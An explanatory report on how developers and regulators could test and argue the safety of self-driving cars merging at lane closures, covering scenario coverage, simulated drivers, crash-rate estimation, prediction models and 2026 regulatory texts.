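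Developers can then turn one recording into many tests by replacing its values with ranges. For the lane closure, they might vary the length of the gap, the speed of the traffic, the distance to the roadworks, how hard the driver behind accelerates or brakes, and when that driver starts. Ten values for each of these five parameters give 100,000 tests.

Developers can also combine separate elements, such as the lane closure and the van that wants the same gap. For example, the traffic can be slow, medium or fast; the gap can be short, medium or long; the driver behind can yield, keep a steady speed or close the gap; and the van can wait, go first, or start and then stop. These four factors give 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of options from different factors at least once, because there are 54 such pairs and each test contains six. Including every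 group of three options from different factors takes 27 tests.

### What coverage can mean

A developer who reports that tests "cover" merging could mean any of several things:

| What the tests cover | Full coverage at the lane closure | What the tests could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Road layouts | Every type of lane closure in the area served | Unusual behaviour by drivers there |
| Passing orders | All six orders of the car, the van and the driver behind | A driver who yields and then changes their mind |
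| Parameter ranges | Gaps from 5 to 20 metres, in steps of 1 metre | A fault that appears only between two steps |
| Pairs of factors | Every traffic speed with every gap length, and so on | A fault that needs three or four factors together |

Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss many larger combinations. A fault might appear only when traffic is fast, the gap between vehicles is short, the driver behind closes it, and the van starts and then stops. A set of nine tests chosen to cover all pairs has only a one in nine chance of including that combination.

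No finite list of scenarios can include every possible manoeuvre, because distances, speeds and times vary continuously and drivers can change their minds at any moment. If three drivers each choose once a second to brake, accelerate or hold their speed, they can produce about 14 million different sequences in five seconds, without counting differences in how hard they brake.

A finite list of test scenarios can miss collisions because the car's behaviour in a negotiation can change abruptly between tested values. The car might merge safely if the driver behind starts to accelerate after 1.3 or 1.4 seconds, but collide if the driver does so after 1.35 seconds, because its planner has just committed to the gap. Reachable sets avoid this problem but leave the car less room.

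Engineers also can't vary a factor they haven't thought of. Before December 2023, few scenario lists would have included a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

### Estimating what is missing

Although developers can't list every scenario, they can estimate how often cars will meet one that is not on the list. Suppose they sort recorded merges into types and keep count of how often each type occurs. If many types have occurred only once, there are probably others that have not occurred yet. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next merge will be of a new type at

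$$P(\text{new})\approx\frac{n_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of merges recorded and $n_1$ the number of types seen exactly once. With 10,000 merges and 40 such types, about one merge in 250 would be new. If developers then record 100,000 merges and 50 types have occurred only once, the figure falls to one in 2,000. A fleet that makes 16,000 such merges a month would still meet a new type about eight times a month.

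The result depends heavily on how developers sort the merges. If the only types are "the driver yields" and "the driver goes first", no new type will turn up once both have been seen, but if every small difference in timing counts as a separate type, almost every merge is new. The formula also assumes that future merges come from the same kind of traffic, so the estimate may not hold in a new city or after a software update that changes how the car approaches other drivers.

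Developers can use the discovery rate to judge when more recording on the same roads will add few new types. The rate doesn't show whether the missing types are dangerous, so even when it is low, the system could have a serious fault in how it handles one of them.

### Simulated drivers that react

Tests with recordings or fixed scripts share another weakness. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page points out that replayed road users cannot respond when the self-driving car departs from the recording. If the car moves into a gap earlier than it originally did, the replayed driver behind keeps going and may drive straight through the car. A closed-loop test therefore needs simulated drivers who react.

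Many of these simulated drivers are learned models that predict one step at a time, and the self-driving car makes its own move at each step.

Waymo runs a public benchmark for the realism of such models. According to *TerraZero* (2026), a model receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and produces 32 simulations of the next 8 seconds, each with up to 128 road users. The scoring software estimates how a measure such as speed is distributed across the 32 simulations, then calculates how probable the recorded value is under that distribution. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists nine measures in three groups: how road users move, how they interact and how they keep to the road. Collisions count for more than most other measures. The 2025 version of the score added a measure of traffic-light violations.

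The final score is between 0 and 1, but even an excellent simulator would not reach 1. If two merging drivers are equally likely to go first, each should go first in about half of the simulations, so only about half would match the recording.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) compares models on the 2025 test. SMART-R1 scored 0.786 overall and 0.811 on interaction, while VBD scored 0.720 and 0.782. The paper's own model, which lets testers adjust how the simulated drivers behave, scored 0.715 overall and lost points mainly on collisions and driving off the road.

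A model can score higher on this measure of realism and still collide more often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755. Models that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725 but collided less often. If simulated drivers crash more often than people do, a tester has to separate the collisions caused by the self-driving car from those caused by the simulator.

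The benchmark also has limits as a test of negotiation:

- It scores only some of the road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the selection favours those who stay visible for long enough to measure reliably.
- Eight seconds can be too short. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fatality-Aware Benchmark of Probabilistic Reaction Prediction*, describe a merge on the I-80 highway in which two drivers travelled side by side for about 20 seconds before one let the other in. The gap had opened and closed again in the meantime.
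- It compares simulated traffic with what people did in recorded situations. It cannot check how the simulated drivers respond to a move that nobody made in the recordings, which is what a test of a new planner often requires.

### Blind spots shared by the simulator and the prediction model

The main danger is that the simulator and the car's prediction model make the same mistakes. If both learned from recordings in which drivers who begin to yield almost never change their minds, the model will not predict such a change and the simulated drivers will not make one. The car could then pass a million simulated merges and still fail on the road, and running more simulations would not reveal the fault.

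For example, simulated drivers trained on the merge recordings discussed earlier may yield to 95% of cars that enter, including a self-driving car that ignores the cues human mergers relied on. The test would then show far fewer conflicts than the car could face on the road.

The overlap occurs in practice. The SMART model supplied predictions for the planners built by Mustafa and colleagues and by Distelzweig and colleagues, and it is also a leading type of traffic simulator. Even two different models can have the same weaknesses if their developers train them on the same public datasets.

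Developers can reduce the overlap by using simulated drivers from a different source. Models trained by driving among copies of themselves do not inherit the gaps in human recordings, although they may drive in ways that no person does. Hand-written driver models have known weaknesses, but these differ from those of learned models. People can also control the other cars, as Siebinga's participants did, but this is slow. Whichever drivers they use, developers should compare the simulated responses with new road encounters that were not used to build either model, particularly ones in which the self-driving car itself was merging.

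### Generated danger and how likely it is

Realistic simulated traffic is mostly uneventful, so testers often add dangerous behaviour. Some programs search for movements by other road users that make the car crash. This can expose a fault, but hardly any driver might make those movements, and a determined driver can sometimes force a collision whatever the car does. Finding such a crash also does not show how often it would happen.

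*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that tries to account for this. The simulator specifies each dangerous behaviour, the condition that triggers it and the probability that it occurs. For example, a rear-end conflict might become possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower. The researchers adjust the probabilities so that the overall accident rate matches real crash statistics. Other simulated road users react to each event, so the tests can also produce combinations that nobody scripted.

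To avoid simulating millions of uneventful trips, a program can make the dangerous behaviour more common and then correct for it. Suppose one yielding driver in 100,000 suddenly accelerates again, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Every resulting crash then counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash. If 10,000 simulated merges produce 200 such crashes, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{200}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{500{,}000}$$

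per merge. Sun and colleagues report that their method of raising the frequency of dangerous events speeds up the estimation of crash rates by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.

The estimated crash rate depends on the assumed probability that a yielding driver changes their mind. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the true rate is one crash in 50,000 merges, ten times the estimate. Crash statistics can help set the overall level, but they rarely record how often drivers yield and then accelerate without causing a crash. They also mostly describe how people behave towards each other, and people may treat a self-driving car differently.

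### Prediction error and driving performance

Simulation also lets researchers check whether a more accurate prediction model makes a car drive better. An open-loop test compares predictions with a fixed recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner uses the predictions to drive the car, so they affect what happens next in the scene.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested three learned prediction models, and a smaller version of each, with two planners. One planner used only the most likely trajectory for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, kept separate plans for different futures. The researchers also tested simple rules of motion and an "oracle" that knew what every road user would do. The table shows the average error in open-loop tests, then the driving score (from 0 to 1) and the number of crashes in the 50 interactive scenes.

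| Prediction model | Average error | Single-path planner: score | Crashes | Contingency planner: score | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 0.746 | 6 | 0.881 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 7 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 0.693 | 5 | 0.836 | 2 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 6 | 0.818 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 8 | 0.850 | 1 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 7 | 0.790 | 4 |
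| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 m | 0.580 | 7 | 0.805 | 2 |
| Simple rules | 2.2–3.9 m | 0.697 | 9 | 0.748 | 2 |

Wayformer had the lowest prediction error of the learned models, but MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, produced the best driving with the contingency planner. With the single-path planner, simple rules did as well as any learned model. Changing the planner improved the driving score for every prediction model, usually by more than changing the prediction model did. Autobot had the same average error as MTR but led to much worse driving with the single-path planner, probably because its predictions kept switching between different futures and the planner had to keep changing course.

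The crash counts are too small to rank the models, since each crash is one scene out of 50. More importantly, the other road users followed their recorded paths and could not react to the car, which is the only reason the oracle was always right. The tests therefore show how well the car avoided other road users, rather than how well it negotiated with them.

Baniodeh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about open-loop tests. In their simulations, some road users followed recordings, while others were learned models that could react. Prediction errors and driving failures both fell as training used more computing power. They argue that open-loop results can be a good guide to driving performance, and that earlier results differed partly because the studies compared models with different designs and training methods.

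Both findings can be right. If a developer enlarges one model and changes nothing else, a lower prediction error probably means better driving. But prediction error is a poor basis for choosing between different models, especially when their errors are close. Bouzidi and colleagues note that only 8 centimetres separated the top 20 entries on one of Waymo's leaderboards. In the INTERACT tests, constant-velocity predictions did almost as well as learned ones on difficult nuPlan scenarios.

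Baniodeh and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence about negotiation than about driving in general. They counted unusually fast or slow progress as failures, as well as collisions, so a model with fewer failures may not have fewer collisions. Because their reactive road users had learned by imitation, they may have had some of the same weaknesses as the models under test.

Developers can also make open-loop scores reflect the consequences of an error. Zhan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a path that ends in a collision may be very close to one that does not. They start from the Brier score, which weather forecasters use. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If a model gives a 95% chance that the driver at the lane closure will yield and the driver closes the gap, the score is $0.95^2+0.95^2\approx1.8$. A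 model that gave yielding a 60% chance would score 0.72.

Zhan and colleagues give more weight to errors about dangerous encounters. They score separately how far a model underestimates real threats and how far it overestimates unlikely ones. Underestimating a threat could send the car into a closing gap, while overestimating one could leave it waiting at roadworks.

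## What a safety case for negotiated driving would have to prove

Worst-case sets, statistical regions, road miles and simulations can all provide evidence that a car can merge safely, but none is enough on its own. A safety case combines them in one argument. It divides the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

Regulators increasingly rely on safety cases. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and monitoring than on tests with pass marks.

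At the lane closure, a developer might want to prove that the car can merge into traffic moving at 5 metres per second without unreasonable risk to anyone. That would take five claims:

1. The developer has stated which manoeuvres other road users may make, and what this assumes about people.
2. For each of these manoeuvres, the car either predicts it or stays safe without predicting it.
3. The car has a safe response at every moment until the merge is complete.
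4. The developer has measured how often people break the assumptions, and the rate is acceptable.
5. The company detects such breaches on the road and changes the system in response.

All five have to hold. Excellent predictions do not help a car that has no way out once it is across the line.

### Which manoeuvres the argument covers

A promise to cover "the full spectrum of possible manoeuvres" could mean every manoeuvre that is physically possible, every one that is reasonably foreseeable, or only those in the developer's recordings. Whether the car can merge at all depends on which definition is used.

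Suppose the driver behind the gap has braked gently for 2.5 seconds, slowing to 2.5 metres per second and widening the gap from 10 to 13.1 metres. The self-driving car, which is 4.5 metres long, begins a three-second lane change. At that moment the driver changes their mind and accelerates. The table shows how soon the gap behind the lorry becomes shorter than the car. The acceleration limit of 10 metres per second squared comes from Althoff and Magdici's reachable sets, and the other two values are examples.

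| Meaning of full coverage | Limit on the driver's acceleration | Time until the car no longer fits | What the developer has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | 10 m/s² | 1.6 s | No vehicle there can exceed the limit |
| Reasonably foreseeable | 3 m/s² | 3.4 s | Drivers exceed the limit very rarely |
| Previously observed | 1.5 m/s² | 5.4 s | Future drivers will behave like recorded ones |

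If the argument covers everything physically possible, the developer has to prove almost nothing about how people behave, but the car cannot finish the merge in time and so is not allowed to start. If the argument covers only behaviour found in the recordings, the merge is easy to justify, but the justification fails when somebody does something that was not recorded. If the foreseeable limit on other vehicles' acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, the car has just enough time to merge. If the limit is 4, the available time falls to 2.8 seconds and the car has to stay in its lane. The whole case may therefore depend on whether acceleration of 4 metres per second squared is reasonably foreseeable.

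European law uses the middle meaning. Under the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex), the values used in critical scenarios should cover what is reasonably foreseeable, including values that existing databases don't contain. Manufacturers have to support their assumptions with evidence, such as recorded driving and accident research. Under the UN rules, regulators would likewise audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

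The most likely gap is a manoeuvre missing from the list. An appendix to the EU regulation gives an example table of events in which vehicles ahead or alongside brake, turn, cut in or drift across, but none of the events involves a vehicle behind. The table is only an illustration, and the regulation deals with lane changes elsewhere, but a developer who worked from the table alone would leave out the driver behind, who matters most in this merge.

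The list also has to include pedestrians. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have safety cases address road users who cannot be expected to respond predictably, such as children and animals. At roadworks, the list also has to include workers, who may step past the cones with their backs to traffic.

### Predicting a manoeuvre or staying safe without predicting it

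Before the car crosses the line, a wrong prediction about the driver behind the gap only delays the merge. If that driver closes the gap, the car stays in its lane and stops before the roadworks. The developer can therefore prove this part of the merge safe without relying on the prediction model. The developer doesn't need the model for the lorry either, if the car stays far enough behind it to allow for hard braking.

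Once the car is crossing, it relies on the prediction that a driver who has made room will keep doing so for about three seconds. This is much narrower than a claim that the model is accurate in general. The best evidence would be recorded merges by self-driving cars, kept out of training, in which the other driver had already eased off. The developer could compare the model's predicted probability that the driver would stop making room with how often drivers did. If the model predicts one in 1,000, checking that takes several thousand merges.

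Ullrich and colleagues write that a learned component in a highly automated car must either never make an error or have a monitor that detects errors and steps in. No prediction model meets the first condition, so the safety case depends on a monitor. In the earlier example, a monitor with a 2-metre threshold took 1.4 seconds to raise the alarm, nearly half the duration of the lane change.

A developer might also satisfy this claim with good average accuracy without testing the one prediction that matters. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) found a similar weakness in draft EU rules, which required cars to anticipate hazards but included no explicit assessment of whether they did. Software updates are another risk. Waymo's school bus fault appeared when a new prediction method interacted with an old courtesy feature, so the developer has to recheck this claim after any change to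 the predictor or the planner.

### A safe response until the merge is complete

While it is in its own lane, a car has a safe response as long as it can stop before the roadworks. It needs more room to keep a safe response during the lane change. The car travels 7.5 metres in the first half of the change. If the driver behind then accelerates, the car needs another 7.5 metres to steer back and 8.5 metres to stop comfortably, so it has to begin the change at least 23.5 metres before the roadworks. From 50 metres away, it reaches that point after 5.3 seconds, whereas it could wait about eight seconds if it only had to be able to stop. A driver needs 2.5 seconds to make enough room, so the car has time to try one driver and perhaps one more.

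After the halfway point, safety depends partly on the driver behind. Suppose that driver is 3 metres back and 1 metre per second faster. If they react within a second, they can avoid a collision by braking very lightly, at 0.25 metres per second squared. If they keep accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, they hit the car after about 1.7 seconds, with a speed difference of just under 10 km/h. The developer can then claim only that the car avoids a collision unless the driver behind ignores a car directly in front, and that any such collision would be mild for people in cars. A motorcyclist in the same position could be badly hurt.

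It is unclear whether regulators would accept that. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft UN text, under which the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and the system must try to make any unavoidable collision less severe. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US car industry group, objects that no driving system can meet an absolute ban, because sensors can be blocked, cars need distance to stop and other road users behave unpredictably. It wants regulators to ask whether the risk is unreasonable.

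The car may count on some cooperation from other road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance Britain proposed on the UN rule against unreasonably disrupting traffic. The guidance would allow normal interaction, such as joining from an on-ramp, even where other road users have to adapt their speed. A merge at roadworks is much the same, but the developer still has to specify how much braking by the other driver counts as normal.

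Developers could test this claim on a track, with a driver who changes their mind at a different moment in each run. The tests need to include the car's real delays. Leung's test car lost its guarantee because its steering responded more slowly than the calculation assumed. The claim is most likely to fail halfway through a lane change, when the self-driving car may be unable to return to its original lane because another car has moved up into the space it left.

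### How often people break the assumptions

Some drivers will make room and then accelerate harder than the assumed limit. Suppose this happens in fewer than one in 2,000 merges, and one in 50 of these breaches leads to a crash. The crash rate is then below

$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\times\frac{1}{50}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

per merge. Measuring the breaches is much quicker than measuring the crashes. To show with 95% confidence that breaches are rarer than one in 2,000, a company needs about 6,000 merges without one. A fleet that makes 16,000 such merges a month, as in the earlier example, could collect these in less than two weeks. To show the crash rate directly, it would need about 300,000 merges without a crash, which would take about 19 months.

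The shortcut depends on the one-in-50 figure, which has to come from track tests or simulation and is the weakest number in the calculation. If half of all breaches led to a crash, the limit would be one crash in 4,000 merges.

Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots as Tools for Precise and Assistive AI Regulation*, suggest that regulators could use statistical guarantees of this kind to certify robots that move among people, and that risk regulation works best where the problem can be quantified. The UN rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but give no number for what is acceptable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that nobody has defined how well such a driver performs or said how to show that a car matches that performance. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation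 document* (2026) would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, either by comparing the car with a model of a reference driver or by judging the car's behaviour.

A developer also needs two separate sets of data on human drivers, one for setting the standard the car has to meet and one for estimating what the driver behind the gap will do. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that data from human drivers should represent people who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. That restriction makes sense for the standard, but in the second set it would remove the people most likely to break the assumptions.

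The most likely gap is that the breach rate comes from merges between human drivers. People may yield less to a car they know will always back down, and the rate may change as they get used to the car.

### Detecting breaches and acting on them

At one breach in 2,000 merges, the fleet in the example would record eight breaches a month. Suppose it records three in the month after a software update. If the true rate had not changed, three or fewer would occur in only about 4% of months, so the company has fairly good evidence that something improved. At one crash every six months, the company would need years of crash counts to detect the same improvement.

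According to Sidley, the draft UN text requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn. It also requires cars to store safety data in a standard format. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants narrower reporting. It argues that a threshold of "medical attention" could include somebody who buys a bandage, and that a car may need towing after a trivial bump that damages a sensor. In the United States, NHTSA asked in 2026 to renew its crash reporting requirement for three years in a streamlined form.

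Thresholds based on injury or damage also leave out near misses, so the company has to count hard braking by other drivers as a failure, even if no regulator asks for the figure.

Besides detecting breaches, a developer has to show that its fixes work. Avride and Waymo both reported fixes, Avride for lane changes and Waymo for school buses, but similar incidents followed their updates. A safety case should treat a fix as untested until the breach rate has fallen on the road.

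### Using operational limits to shrink the claim

A developer who cannot prove all this for every lane closure can narrow the car's operational design domain, which sets out the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car is meant to operate. Under the draft UN text, the domain also describes other road users and the traffic. Each limit on the domain removes something the developer would have to prove, but adds a smaller claim in its place.

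| Limit | No longer needs proof | Needs proof instead |
|---|---|---|
| Merge only in traffic slower than 20 km/h | Safe gaps in fast traffic | The car measures traffic speed correctly and can wait safely |
| Never merge in front of a motorcyclist | That a low-speed impact is acceptable for a rider | The car recognises motorcyclists, even partly hidden ones |
| Plan routes around known lane closures | The merge on those routes | The car can stop safely at closures that appear without notice |

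The speed limit is especially effective because RSS requires a gap more than three times as long at 15 metres per second as at 5. Slow traffic also makes any collisions that still happen less severe.

The most likely gap is that the car doesn't detect when it has left its permitted conditions. Waymo's cars, for example, kept entering construction zones on freeways. The British draft principles require a car to recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it might exceed them.

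Operational limits can exclude conditions such as snow but not drivers who change their minds, because their behavior becomes apparent only during the merge. Cruise and Zoox temporarily restricted turns or speeds after their crashes. A safety case would set such limits before any crash and state what evidence would justify lifting them.

### What laws and standards ask

No single text requires the five claims in this form. The table gives the status of the main laws and standards.

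| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it asks about other road users |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, possible adoption in late January 2027 | Safety of a competent and careful driver |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Approved in June 2026, not binding by itself | The same technical approach |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | In force | Scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour |
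| British statement of safety principles | Draft of June 2026, consultation closed in September | Predict hazards, be predictable, interact safely |
| US federal practice | Self-certification, crash reports and recalls | No specific test before sale |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022, voluntary | Find hazards that arise without a broken part |
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020, voluntary | Cover interactions with people in a safety case |
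| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary | Justify the safety of AI components |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Published in 2025, voluntary | Design and test the whole automated driving system |

The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. It would bind places that apply it, such as the EU and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting the template into national law, and must explain in writing if it cannot. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two further rounds of amendments to the UN rules.

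In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Federal regulators therefore deal with a faulty prediction mainly after it has caused trouble. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules.

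In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain's Parliament chose a version of the standard that a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Law Commissions had also considered requiring it to be as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The draft safety principles describe how a car should behave to meet the chosen standard, such as by acting in ways that other road users understand. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

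Examiners could watch for such behaviour. British officials have adapted the framework for human driving tests, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard based on drivers good enough to train as examiners. A driving test would probably expose a car that merges clumsily every time, but it would reveal little about rare faults. An examiner who watched 20 merges would have a 99% chance of missing a fault that appears in one merge in 2,000.

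Under the four voluntary standards, the developer decides what rate of wrong predictions is acceptable. ISO 21448 is the most relevant because it covers hazards that arise while every part of the car works as designed, and a dangerously wrong prediction can be one of them. UL 4600 is the one built around a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 are specifications that rank below full international standards.

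### Whether a good overall record is enough

The argument for judging a car by its overall record is strong. At the crash rates Waymo reports, its fleet has about 50 fewer injury crashes a month than average drivers would have over the same miles. A regulator who kept the cars off the road until the company had an argument for every hazard would give up that benefit, and the list of hazards has no natural end. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation similarly complains that the UN rules do not define how much validation is sufficient and could lead to open-ended testing.

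Driving also reveals hazards that nobody thought to put in the argument, such as the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix.

But a company has no safety record when it first asks to operate. The British government gave this as one reason for not setting a numerical target in *Automated vehicles*. It expects early fleets to be too small for statistically significant results, and notes that crash figures arrive too late for a decision on authorisation. It adds that crash rates vary between types of road and that some police data are unreliable.

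An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. If a fleet prevented 50 injuries to people in cars each month but caused five more to cyclists, the total would still fall by 45. The British draft says that self-driving cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A good overall record also doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place, especially when every car in the fleet shares it.

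The two sides often disagree less in practice than in principle, because a regulator can restrict a manoeuvre without stopping the fleet. In the earlier example, one lane-closure merge in 20,000 leads to an injury, so 16,000 merges a month lead to 0.8 injury crashes. Stopping all the cars would prevent these but allow the 50 that the fleet avoids. Routing the cars around lane closures would prevent most of the 0.8 and keep nearly all of the benefit. US recalls already work somewhat like this, since NHTSA can pursue a specific defect whatever the company's average safety record.

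The dispute matters in practice when a fault affects a maneuver the car cannot avoid. Avride's cars had trouble with ordinary lane changes, and a city robotaxi that never changes lanes is hardly usable. The regulator then has to weigh a known fault against the benefit of the whole service. A record like Waymo's would matter a lot in that decision, but a company with a short record would have to rely almost entirely on its safety case.
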